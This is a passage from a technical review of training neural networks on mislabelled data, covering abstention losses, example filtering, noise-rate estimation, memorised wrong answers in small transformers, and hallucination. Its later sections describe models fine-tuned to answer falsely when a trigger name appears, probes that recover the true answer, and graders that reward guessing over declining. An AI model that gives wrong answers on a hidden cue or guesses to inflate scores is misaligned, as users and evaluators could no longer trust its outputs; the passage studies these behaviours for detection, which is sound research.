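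By Lemma 2, if α stays fixed, the network eventually abstains on everything or on nothing. When α is close to zero, the abstention probability quickly approaches one and learning almost stops. Otherwise, Lemma 1 implies that the given label's score keeps rising, which lowers (1 − r)h. Once this falls below α, the abstention score starts to fall too.

The argument is a sketch because it follows one example as if training on the others didn't affect it. In a real network the examples share weights. If the network can't tell a group of smudged images apart, their random labels push the shared weights in different directions, h stays near 2.30, and abstention can persist at a fixed α. Abstention disappears only if the network learns details that let it fit each label separately. Lemma 2 is therefore best read as describing what memorisation does to abstention.

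The experiments support this reading. With α fixed at various values, abstention went to either zero or 100%. In runs where the network had abstained on the smudged images, abstention fell steeply at epochs 60 and 120, when Thulasidasan and colleagues halved the learning rate. Smaller steps apparently let the network fit individual labels more precisely. Accuracy on new images fell once this began.

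The rising schedule delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In the smudge experiment, abstention held steady at about 10% of the training images between epochs 120 and 150. After the next cut in the learning rate, at epoch 160, the network began to memorise. The near-perfect abstention on smudges was measured at the epoch with the best validation results, not at the end of training. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that epoch by tracking the real-class outputs on validation images with labels they assumed to be correct.

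In his thesis, Thulasidasan replaced the schedule for α with a feedback controller that keeps the abstention rate near an estimated noise rate. The controller adjusts α according to the current gap between the abstention rate and its target, the accumulated past gap, and how quickly the gap is changing. If the target is 10% and the network abstains on only 6%, the controller lowers α to raise the rate. On STL-10, the abstention rate reached its target after about 60 epochs and stayed there. Abstention was very accurate for images with smudges or blur. It was less accurate for images of monkeys, but no worse than the best result without the controller.

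The controller needs a good estimate of the noise rate, which Thulasidasan proposes getting by checking the labels of a small sample. It doesn't need a clean validation set to choose when to stop. The target sets only how many images the network abstains on, so the network still has to learn which ones.

More recent versions build the noise rate into the loss. Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, applied abstention to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They changed the penalty to

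α |log((1 − η)/(1 − r))|

where η is the estimated noise rate. The penalty is zero when r equals η, so it no longer pushes abstention all the way to zero. If η is the same for every pixel, however, the penalty alone favours a little abstention everywhere rather than full abstention on the mislabelled pixels. The classification loss has to create that difference.

Moustafa and colleagues also let α rise along a curve. α is its final value multiplied by t to the power γ, where t is the elapsed share of the abstention phase. At γ = 2, α is only a quarter of its final value halfway through the phase. They tested the method on surgical images, moving some region boundaries and swapping some classes in the labels. On a cataract-surgery dataset with 25% noise, a version with a separate abstention probability for each class improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by 5.35 percentage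 points over the same loss without abstention.

### Whether an extra class changes the meaning of abstention

Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) object in *RISAN* that using an extra class for abstention changes what abstention means. They think abstention should cover regions where two classes overlap, whereas a class normally describes a group of inputs that belong together.

The loss of Thulasidasan and colleagues can still produce abstention when classes overlap. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the network can't memorise its label. Then h averages log 2, or 0.69. At α = 0.3, the abstention probability settles at 0.57, with 0.22 each for cat and dog, so the network abstains. It can abstain on such images even if they don't look alike.

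But α is not the cost of abstaining in Chow's rule, which uses only the largest class probability. Chow's rule treats the cat-or-dog image the same as one with a probability of 0.5 for cat and the rest spread evenly over nine other classes. For the second image, however, h averages 1.79, so at α = 0.8 the network would answer the first and abstain on the second. Someone who knows the costs of a wrong answer and of a refusal therefore can't set α directly from those costs.

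Kalra and colleagues designed their own network, RISAN, around such costs. It handles two classes, +1 and −1, and has two outputs, a score f and a non-negative width ρ. It answers +1 if f is above ρ and −1 if f is below −ρ, and it abstains in between. Because ρ can depend on the input, the network can require a stronger score for some images than for others. If abstaining costs c and the given label is y, the loss is

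L = 2cσ(yf − ρ) + 2(1 − c)σ(yf + ρ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(γt))

Well away from the boundaries, the loss is close to 0 for a right answer, 2c for abstaining and 2 for a wrong answer. Apart from the factor of two, these are the penalties in Chow's rule, and Kalra and colleagues prove that minimising the expected loss leads to that rule. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss has an upper limit, so a single wrong label can't dominate it.

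RISAN was compared with SelectiveNet and the deep abstaining classifier on pairs of classes. On handwritten ones and sevens, the deep abstaining classifier rejected nothing, but this is hardly a failure because its accuracy was already 99.7%.

RISAN's advantage was larger with uniform label noise. At 20% noise and low rejection rates, it was at least 6 to 7 points more accurate than the other methods on both cats versus dogs and automobiles versus trucks. At 40% noise, the advantage was about 10 points on cats versus dogs and 5 on automobiles versus trucks. These results favour RISAN's loss when errors are arbitrary, but the experiments didn't include errors that follow a visible feature, where the abstention class should help most.

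A method can in principle use both an extra output for abstention and an explicit rejection cost. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes such methods. Some of their losses are Bayes-consistent, meaning that minimising them with unlimited data and a flexible enough model gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections. So Kalra and colleagues' objection applies more to the particular loss than to the extra output.

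### Guarantees for learning when to abstain

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data*, prove that a model can learn which inputs have unreliable labels without anyone marking those inputs. They assume two classes and two kinds of input, informative ones with mostly correct labels and uninformative ones with labels closer to coin flips. Uninformative inputs also appear at test time, and the model should abstain on them.

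Their method uses a predictor, which chooses a class, and a selector, which decides whether to answer. The selector's loss on one training example is:

- β if it answers and the predictor disagrees with the given label
- 1 if it abstains and the predictor agrees with the given label
- 0 otherwise

Suppose the predictions differ from the labels on a fraction e of a group of similar inputs. The average loss is βe for answering and 1 − e for abstaining, so the selector should answer when e is below 1/(1 + β). The experiments use β = 3, which puts the cut-off at 25%. In the paper's data model, a perfect predictor's outputs differ from the labels on fewer than 25% of informative inputs and more than 25% of uninformative ones. With purely random labels the figure is 50%, so the selector should abstain.

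Zhang and colleagues show that, with enough data and a good enough predictor, the selector that minimises this loss is close to the best possible one, even if most of the training labels are random. More examples are needed when the two kinds of input are closer in noise level.

One condition of the guarantee is that some selector available to the method can separate the two kinds of input. The unreliability therefore has to be visible in the input, so the guarantee formalises the smudge case and doesn't cover arbitrary errors on clear images.

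Another condition rules out the networks that cause most of the trouble. For a finite set F of possible predictors and a target error ε, the theorem requires at least

24β log(|F|/δ)/ε

training examples, where δ is a small allowed chance of failure. A set of predictors that can fit every possible two-class labelling of n examples must contain at least 2ⁿ of them. At β = 3, the theorem would then require about 50n/ε examples, far more than n. So the guarantee doesn't cover a network that can memorise its whole training set, which would leave the selector no disagreements to learn from.

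Zhang and colleagues alternate between training two networks, a predictor and a selector. The predictor gives more weight to examples that the selector accepts, and the selector learns from how often the predictor matched each label over the last ten epochs. Averaging over epochs should make this signal less sensitive to late memorisation.

They tested the method on two image collections with known informative and uninformative parts. In one, pictures of clothing were informative and handwritten digits were not. In the other, the SVHN house numbers, the digits 0 to 4 were informative and 5 to 9 were not. The table gives average precision, which measures how well each method ranks informative images above uninformative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.

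| Data and label noise | Softmax confidence | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing and digits, random labels on digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN, random labels on 5 to 9 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| The same, with much less data | 0.952 | 0.972 |
| Clothing and digits, smallest gap in noise | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| SVHN, smallest gap in noise | 0.955 | 0.931 |

When the uninformative labels were completely random and data was plentiful, ordinary confidence was nearly perfect. The selector helped more when there was less data, and also on clothing and digits when both kinds of image had noisy labels. On SVHN with the smallest gap in noise, the selector did worse than confidence, although a version that shared features between predictor and selector scored 0.956.

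On real data, the selector's advantage was mostly at low coverage. For a set of loan records, its error was 15.1% on the tenth of cases it ranked highest, compared with 20.4% for ordinary confidence. At 50% coverage, the selector's error was 33.3%, higher than the 31.2% for ordinary confidence.

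## Finding mislabelled training examples when errors are arbitrary

When errors are arbitrary, mislabelled pictures have no smudge or other visible feature that a network could learn to associate with errors. The only sign of an error is that the label disagrees with what the network has learned from other pictures. This disagreement makes it possible to look for errors in the training set, where every picture has a label to check.

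The check works only if the network has not already fitted the label in question. One way to ensure this is to train a classifier on part of the data, use it to classify the rest, and remove every example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) reports that researchers were already doing this in 1999.

Suppose 36 of 100 pictures in ten classes have wrong labels, and a classifier is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly. It will disagree with about 35.6 of the wrong labels and 6.4 of the correct ones. Removing these 42 pictures leaves 58, of which fewer than 1% have wrong labels. If only one label in 100 were wrong, the same classifier would throw out about ten correct labels to catch it. Cleaning therefore helps most when many labels are wrong and the classifier is still accurate, but heavy noise makes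 classifiers less accurate.

### Cleaning with the abstaining classifier

Thulasidasan and colleagues used their deep abstaining classifier to find mislabelled training images. They trained it on the noisy data and chose the epoch at which its real-class outputs performed best on a validation set. They then ignored the abstention output and removed every training image whose given label differed from the network's prediction at that epoch. Finally, they trained an ordinary network from scratch on the remaining images.

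They compared the result with ordinary training on all the data, and with an "oracle" that removes every mislabelled example and no others. The CIFAR networks in the table are ResNet-34s, and the Fashion-MNIST network is a ResNet-18. The last two columns give the share of the training set that the method removed and the share of the remaining labels that are wrong.

| Data, labels randomised | Ordinary training | After cleaning | Oracle | Removed | Noise left |
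|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.94% | 92.91% | 92.56% | 24% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 85.35% | 90.71% | 90.95% | 41% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 79.74% | 86.30% | 88.92% | 56% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 67.17% | 74.84% | 86.43% | 75% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 69.15% | 73.55% | 77.15% | 18% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 29.50% | 32.16% | 58.50% | 87% | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80% | 88.61% | 90.79% | 93.63% | 88% | 4% |

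When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels are randomised, cleaning comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the oracle. If a tenth of the randomised labels are right by chance, about 18,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong. The method removed roughly 17,100 of these, along with 3,400 correct ones, which is close to the calculation above.

At 80% noise, the cleaned set keeps only 10,500 of about 14,000 correct labels and still includes 2,000 wrong ones. The results are worse on CIFAR-100, where cleaning leaves about 44 correctly labelled images per class out of a possible 104, and a third of the remaining labels are wrong. The gain over ordinary training is under three points, compared with 29 for the oracle. The method also discards more than half of the correct labels on Fashion-MNIST, but that dataset is easy enough for a network to do well with the few thousand images that remain.

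(One entry in the paper can't be right. For CIFAR-100 at 40% it reports that removing 25% of the data left 1% noise. Even if every removed label had been wrong, nearly 20% of the rest would be too.)

Thulasidasan and colleagues say an advantage of the method is that it needs no trusted data, but they assume that the validation labels are clean. As with early stopping, this assumption hardly matters under symmetric noise but could matter when errors depend on the class.

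It's also unclear how much abstention contributes. The removal rule uses the network's mistakes on the real classes, not its abstention output, so an ordinary network at its best epoch could apply the same rule, but the paper's main comparison doesn't include such a network. Abstaining during training plausibly helps, because it weakens the training signal from labels the network can't predict, which delays memorisation.

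### Keeping the examples with the lowest loss

Permanently removing an example is risky because the network may be wrong about it. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) instead selects examples afresh in every batch. It trains two networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each network selects the examples in the batch on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. A network that trained on its own selections would keep reinforcing its own mistakes. Exchanging selections reduces this problem because the two networks make somewhat different mistakes.

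In epoch T, each network keeps a share

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

of the batch, where τ is the noise rate. With batches of 128 and half the labels wrong, it keeps 122 examples in the first epoch, 96 in the fifth, and 64 from the tenth onwards. The schedule relies on the usual order of learning and is meant to reach its strictest level before the network fits the wrong labels.

On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, co-teaching reached 91.32% accuracy over the last ten epochs, compared with 66.05% for ordinary training. When 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one other class, co-teaching reached 87.63% and ordinary training 56.52%. At 20% symmetric noise, co-teaching reached 97.25% and ordinary training 94.05%, but correcting the loss for estimated noise rates did better than both, at 98.80%.

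Selecting examples by low loss is flawed because it also favours easy pictures. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.05 for a correctly labelled hairless cat in an odd pose, which is a loss of 3.0. A blurry dog mislabelled "cat" might get a cat probability of 0.3, which is a loss of 1.2. Co-teaching would keep the blurry dog and drop the hairless cat, and if it does so in every epoch, the network never learns what hairless cats look like. The second network doesn't fix this, because both networks are likely to have high loss on the same hard pictures.

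Keeping a fixed share of each batch also causes some errors. If half the labels are wrong on average, a batch of 128 will contain 64 correct ones, give or take five or six. The method always keeps 64, so it discards some correct examples when there are more than that and keeps some wrong ones when there are fewer. It also requires the noise rate as an input. Han and colleagues supplied the true rate in their experiments and suggest estimating it from validation data when it is unknown.

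### Asking the neighbours

An image's loss is computed from the read-out, which in several of the networks described earlier fitted wrong labels while the features still separated the true classes. Comparing an image with its neighbours in feature space avoids most or all of the read-out. Bahri and colleagues train a preliminary network on the noisy data and record each image's class scores before the softmax. For each training image, they find the k images with the most similar scores and remove the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. They then train a final network on the remaining images.

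They prove that the vote agrees with a label exactly when the label is the most probable class for that input, under smoothness assumptions and away from class boundaries. For two classes, k has to satisfy

K₁ log²(1/δ) log n / Δ² ≤ k ≤ K₂ min(S^D, Δ^(D/a)) n

Here n is the number of uncorrupted examples, Δ is the distance of the class probability from one half, D is the number of dimensions, δ is the allowed chance of failure and a describes how smoothly the class probabilities vary. K₁ and K₂ are constants. S is the smallest distance between any two corrupted examples. The lower limit makes the vote large enough to be reliable, and the upper limit keeps the voting examples close by. The dependence on S means that errors do much more harm when they are close together than when they are far apart.

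The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for real networks. With 50 dimensions and S = 0.5, S^D is about 10⁻¹⁵, so no realistic dataset leaves any room between the two limits unless K₂ is extremely large. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, whereas the preliminary network has learned them from the same wrong labels.

The experiments are still consistent with what the theorem implies about spread-out errors. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using a trusted 5% of the data, the neighbour filter matched or beat competing methods when wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. It did worse when errors followed a fixed swap from one class to another. This may be because a single wrong label can then win the neighbours' vote. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog" and an image's ten nearest neighbours are all cats, "dog" wins 17% of the time and ties another 20%. With 100 neighbours it wins only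 about 2% of the time, but they are less likely to all be cats.

The features also have to come from early in training, or from training that resists memorisation, because in the fully fitted vision transformers and wide ResNets described earlier, a vote among neighbours would mostly have confirmed the wrong labels.

Li, Xiong and Hoi, in *Learning from Noisy Data with Robust Representation Learning*, took the latter route in 2021. Their network squeezes its features into 50 dimensions and learns, without using labels, to give two altered versions of an image similar features. After a few epochs of warm-up they compute a soft label for every image, which is a set of class probabilities:

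qᵢ = ½ pᵢ + ½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ

Here pᵢ is the network's own prediction, and the sum averages the 200 nearest neighbours' soft labels from the previous epoch, giving closer neighbours more weight. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, an image keeps its given label if q for that label exceeds 0.1. Otherwise, it is relabelled as the top class if q for that class exceeds 0.9. If neither condition holds, the image is excluded from the losses that use labels.

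Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "dog". If the network predicts 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and the image's neighbours average 0.94 and 0.01, then q is 0.92 for cat and 0.03 for dog, and the method relabels the image "cat". If the picture were less clear and q were 0.80 for cat and 0.12 for dog, the wrong label would stay. The method replaces a label only when its q is below 0.1, the probability that random guessing would give.

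With 50% symmetric noise, the soft labels cut the share of wrong labels to 5% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 94.3% and 74.8%, compared with 57.9% and 37.3% for ordinary training. The cleaning accounts for only part of this gain, since removing mixup lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 89.5%, and removing the loss that pulls each image towards its class average lowered it to 85.9%.

### Later abstention losses

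The remaining methods drop nothing. They let the network abstain on doubtful labels during training and hope that it learns less from them. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) does this with the gambler's loss:

L = −log(p + r/λ)

where p is the probability of the given label, r is the probability of abstaining, and λ lies between 1 and the number of classes. The name comes from a bettor who may keep some money back. Putting everything on abstention gives a loss of log λ whatever the label is, so a smaller λ makes abstaining more attractive. (The paper's introduction to the loss has this the wrong way round, but its theorems are consistent with the formula.)

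*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* works out the ideal response to an input whose most common label has probability q. If λ is below 1/q, the network should abstain completely. Otherwise it should give abstention a probability of

r = λ(1 − q)/(λ − 1)

and put the rest on the most common label. For a clear cat under 40% symmetric noise, q is 0.64, so at λ = 2 the ideal r is 0.72. But that is the ideal r for every clear cat, including the 64% with correct labels.

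On MNIST, the trained network still gave mislabelled digits higher abstention scores than correctly labelled ones. The paper attributes this to the mislabelled points being more uncertain, but a clear 7 with a random label is no more uncertain than any other clear 7. The difference must therefore come from the network responding to individual training examples, much as it does when it memorises them. This difference is useful for cleaning a dataset but doesn't help with new images.

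The same theory gives a rule for when to stop training. Before memorisation starts, the training loss should level off near

H(a) + (1 − a) log(λ − 1), where H(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

and a is the share of correct labels. With a = 0.64 and λ = 9.99 this is 1.44. The rule needs the noise rate but no validation set. On MNIST with a corruption rate of 50%, it stopped training after 18 epochs on average, at 98.0% accuracy. Stopping by validation accuracy took 115 epochs and ended at 79.7%, which is a suspiciously poor baseline given how early held-out accuracy usually peaks.

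The loss alone did not help consistently. On CIFAR-10 at 50% corruption, it scored 40.6%, slightly below the 41.1% from ordinary training. A version that sets λ for each image based on how concentrated the network's current class probabilities are reached 51.9% without knowing the noise rate. All three scores are low for CIFAR-10. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) introduced the loss for abstaining at test time. One of the paper's conference reviewers judged its improvement over SelectiveNet at that task to be marginal.

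Schneider, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Deep Abstaining Classifier*, went back to the loss of Thulasidasan and colleagues and changed its penalty. Their version is

L = (1 − r)h + α(η − r̄)²

where h is the cross-entropy over the real classes, η is an estimate of the noise rate, and r̄ is the average abstention probability over a batch. Abstaining too little now costs as much as abstaining too much. At η = 5%, a batch with an average of 20% incurs a penalty of 0.0225α. The weight α stays constant, so the result no longer depends on a schedule tied to the length of training.

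They trained networks to detect two conditions in chest X-rays, flipping some of the labels. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one.

| Training loss | Pleural effusion, 5% noise | 15% | Cardiomegaly, 5% noise | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.6% | 91.3% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.8% | 92.6% | 79.1% | 78.6% |
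| Abstaining | 92.3% | 90.2% | 84.0% | 74.0% |
| Informed abstaining | 93.1% | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.1% |

The informed loss did best at most noise levels, but with 500 test images many of the confidence intervals overlap. It was also given the exact rate of the added noise as η, which users won't have. Schneider and colleagues leave the effect of a bad estimate to future work. They report that the abstention rate settled near η, but not whether the network abstained on the images with flipped labels.

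The networks scored up to 86.8% at "50% noise", which is puzzling because flipping half the labels at random in a two-class task leaves nothing to learn. The noise must have been milder than "50%" suggests.

Schneider and colleagues' informed loss did less well in a later test on segmentation. Moustafa and colleagues compared it with the plain abstaining loss on two sets of surgical images, and the plain loss did better on both at every noise level above zero. On the cataract images at 25% noise, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 60.6% for the plain loss, 58.2% for the informed loss and 52.3% for cross-entropy. Moustafa and colleagues chose the settings at the highest noise level only, which may have favoured one loss over another.

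Their own framework combines their penalty with any loss used in place of h. On the cataract images at 25% noise, adding abstention raised the overlap from 55.1% to 61.3% with symmetric cross-entropy and from 55.7% to 59.5% with generalised cross-entropy. At 5% noise, it barely improved the overlap or slightly reduced it with all three cross-entropy losses. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a cleaner mostly discards correct labels when there are few errors. Moustafa and colleagues created part of the noise by shifting the boundaries of regions, which gave those errors a visible location, so these gains aren't purely evidence about arbitrary errors.

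### Estimating the noise rate

Co-teaching, the gambler's stopping rule and the informed losses all need a noise rate. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) obtains one by applying selective classification to the training data. It estimates the probability that each true class receives each label, assuming that errors depend only on the true class.

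For the class "cat", they train a scorer on half of the data to tell images labelled "cat" from the rest. On the other half, they choose the score threshold that gives the highest share of "cat" labels among the images above it, while keeping a minimum number of images. Nearly all the images kept should really be cats, because wrong labels are scattered while true cats resemble one another. The labels on these images can therefore be used to estimate how often cats are given each label. If 192 of 300 are labelled "cat" and 12 are labelled "dog", the estimates are 64% for "cat" and 4% for "dog".

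An older method reads the same probabilities off the network's softmax output for the single image that looks most like a cat. One bad output ruins that estimate, and networks' probabilities are often bad. Counting labels over hundreds of images is much safer. For a fixed rule that accepts m images, de Juan and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

C(R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ)/m)

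where K is the number of classes, R is the smallest share of non-cats that any rule could accept at that coverage, and ε is how far the chosen rule falls short of the best one. C is 2 divided by the gap between the chance that a cat gets the label "cat" and the highest chance that any other class gets it. Under 40% symmetric noise the gap is 0.6 and C is 3.3, so a 1% share of non-cats can shift the estimate by about three points.

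The second term is loose. With ten classes, 300 accepted images and δ = 0.05, it is 0.19, although the typical sampling error for a share of 64% is under 0.03. The paper's bound for the version that searches for a threshold has a far larger constant. It exceeds 1 at this sample size, so it guarantees nothing. In practice, however, the method's error on handwritten digits and on a dataset of letters kept shrinking as the data grew, while the older method's error levelled off.

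The value of a better estimate depends on how it is used. Thulasidasan and colleagues' comparison includes a method that corrects the loss using these probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels randomised, it scored 64.30% with the true probabilities and 54.64% with estimated ones, so estimation lowered its score by about ten points. Even with the true probabilities, it did worse than ordinary training, which scored 67.17%. Knowing that 4% of cats are labelled "dog" also doesn't identify which cats are mislabelled.

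### Results on real noisy datasets

Most of these experiments used noise that the researchers added. The gains are smaller on data with real label errors. The labels in Clothing1M, for example, come from the text around pictures on shopping websites. Ordinary training reached 69.21% accuracy on this dataset, while Li and colleagues reached 74.84%, or 74.97% when they classified test images by their neighbours. The closest competing method reached 74.48%.

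WebVision consists of pictures from web searches. On its first 50 classes, co-teaching scored 63.6% and Li and colleagues' classifier scored 76.3%. Without the cleaning step, which relabels and removes images, their classifier still scored 75.5%, so most of the improvement over co-teaching came from how they trained the features. Web searches also return pictures that belong to none of the classes, and relabelling cannot correct these.

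Schneider and colleagues tested their informed loss on 10,000 intensive-care X-rays from the university hospital in Bonn, with labels that a language model had extracted from radiologists' reports. About 5% of the labels were wrong, according to earlier checks. The informed loss reached an AUROC of 83.8%, compared with 80.4% for the plain abstaining loss and 78.7% for cross-entropy. The gain is large for so little noise, but the test set had only 187 images.

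### Declining at test time

A network trained on a cleaned dataset is more accurate and still assigns every input a class. The final network of Thulasidasan and colleagues has no abstention output. Schneider and colleagues keep the output during training but ignore it at test time because, they argue, the test labels are clean. Both choices make sense if the errors are arbitrary. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) instead describes a classifier for cancer pathology reports that has an abstention output for each of five tasks and keeps using these outputs on new reports, since some reports are themselves confusing.

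Cleaning may even make it harder for a network to abstain well. Suppose a hundred blurred pictures could equally be cats or dogs, and half have each label. If a network slightly favours "cat" for all of them, a cleaning method that removes examples whose labels disagree with the network's predictions will remove the fifty labelled "dog". The next network, trained on the fifty labelled "cat", learns to answer "cat" with near certainty when its confidence should be 0.5. A confidence threshold would then accept blurred pictures that it should reject. Bahri and colleagues suggest sending suspect examples to a person instead of deleting them, and a person could at least tell a blurred picture from a wrong label.

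## Noisy training answers and abstention in language models

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is also a classifier. It gives a softmax probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A false answer in the training text therefore acts like a wrong label. Dankers and Titov showed that language models trained to sort texts into classes memorise wrong labels. Models that write out their answers also memorise false answers.

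### Memorised wrong answers

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. The first was to add two four-digit numbers. They gave a four-layer model 40,000 sums and replaced 5% of the answers with random numbers that differed from the true answer in every digit, so correct addition couldn't produce any part of a wrong answer.

The second task used invented people. Some training sentences stated single facts, for example that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Others asked questions that combined two facts, such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. To answer "Helen", the model must first identify Drew. Du and colleagues replaced 5% of the answers to these questions with random names. They also tried 2% and 10% noise on the sums and 10% on the questions, with similar results.

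Like most image networks, the addition model learned the general pattern before it memorised the wrong labels. By step 4,000, it gave the true answer to almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, or about 250 passes through the data, it began to switch to the wrong answers from its training data. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of them and still got nearly every new sum right.

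Image networks usually lost more accuracy than that, but most of them had far more noise to fit. Du and colleagues chose low noise rates to find out why a few wrong answers do so little harm. They expect accuracy on new inputs to collapse eventually as the noise rises.

They used the logit lens, which applies the model's read-out to the features of an earlier layer, to check whether the trained model still represented the true answer internally. They looked only at the first digit of each answer because it largely determines the rest. When they gave the model the correct first digit of a memorised sum, it completed the true answer almost perfectly.

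At layer 2, the lens gave the true first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, roughly chance. One layer later, at the end of the network, it gave the true digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%. The lens needs no training, so it can't have learned the true answers from the experimenters' labels.

For the questions about people, Du and colleagues fitted a linear probe using the true answers. At layer 5, the probe identified the right person for just over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. With 5% noise, only 320 questions were mislabelled, and the researchers tested the probe on a fifth of them, about 64. The sampling error is therefore about six percentage points, far too small to explain the difference.

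These results are direct evidence that a language model can reproduce a wrong answer while still computing the right one. The addition model's read-out works reasonably well on layer 2, so the final layer must be replacing the true digit with the memorised one. The rewinding experiments on VGG-16 also pointed to a late layer as the source of the fault. Du and colleagues saw the same two stages in a model with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B (about half a billion weights), which they reset and trained on the noisy sums.

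### What the memorised answers depend on

A model could store each wrong answer in a separate look-up table that goes straight from the question to the wrong name, without reasoning through the intermediate person. To test this, Du and colleagues found the directions in a layer's features that identified the intermediate person, and deleted them until a linear probe could name that person less than 10% of the time. A look-up table wouldn't need this information, yet deleting it substantially lowered the probability of the memorised answers, especially at layer 2. It lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions even more.

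They also disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the addition model, two important heads read the thousands digits of the two numbers. Disabling them badly damaged correct addition and did less harm to the memorised answers. Disabling two others, which read the hundreds digits, harmed the memorised answers about as much but barely affected addition. This makes sense, because the thousands digits nearly determine the first digit of a sum, while distinguishing one mislabelled sum from thousands of others requires more of the input.

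Memorisation changed the inside of the network only slightly. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before the model memorised this example, one hidden unit was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards its overall pattern was much the same but noisier, and its activation for this example had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues then copied hidden-unit activations from an early version of the model into the finished one, a layer at a time. Copying them into the higher layers sharply weakened the memorised answers and returned accuracy on new sums to 100%.

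In this model, memorising consists largely of small exceptions to the usual behaviour of units that otherwise work as before, which would explain why accuracy on new sums hardly falls. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial language models. The addition model was trained on each sum about 600 times, whereas large models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times. The small models also had no earlier training, and they answered without writing out any steps.

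### Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Evidence from larger, pre-trained models involves a different kind of error. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule if it contained Bob. For sums, Bob's rule counted a result as true only if its first digit was one too high, so 3012 + 2473 = 6485 was "true" for Bob.

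They fitted linear probes to the models' features on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either. On Bob's questions the two often differ. Probes on the middle layers usually predicted the correct answer rather than the model's output, even though they had not been trained on any prompt with Bob in it.

Mallen and colleagues measured success on a scale from 0% to 100%. At 0%, a probe matches one trained to predict Bob's answers, and at 100% it matches one trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's questions. The best method reached 89%, and 75% when trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. In that second test, the ends of the scale averaged AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, so 75% is an AUROC of about 0.79. The result depended on the subject, with 92% for judging sentiment and 40% for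 science questions. Two methods that learn a direction without correct answers reached 15% and 36% when trained on all the prompts.

Bob's errors resemble structured noise more than random wrong labels. They follow a rule, a visible word marks them, and the same model also had to answer Alice's questions correctly. Training therefore favoured keeping the features that lead to correct answers. The fine-tuning method also changed the weights only slightly, which may have protected those features. The experiment shows that a model can output a wrong answer without losing the right one, but it isn't evidence about what happens when a model memorises arbitrary errors one by one.

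Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that measures how far a question's probe outputs, taken from every layer, lie from the distribution of outputs on Alice's easy questions. A system could decline to answer whenever this distance is large. The distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples of Bob's. However, the test measured how well the detector recognised Bob's prompts, including those where his rule happens to give the right answer, so part of its success may come from the presence of Bob's name in the prompt.

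Later work tries to access such information without an external probe. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states.

### Why a model guesses when it could decline

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", whereas a standard image classifier has no output for abstaining. But the language model still has to learn when to write those words, and its training may do little to encourage this.

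Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would produce false statements even if their training text contained no errors. Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the text. Sentences about birthdays nearly always give a date, so a well-trained model learns that a date should come next, but it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 365 days. A date drawn from those probabilities will be wrong 364 times out of 365, in a sentence as fluent as a true one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

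Later training could teach the model to decline in such cases. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) explains that, according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual way of grading works against this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 600 of the 1,000 questions on a test, and its best guess on each of the other 400 has a 10% chance of being right. If it guesses on all 400, it can expect 40 more right answers and 360 wrong ones.

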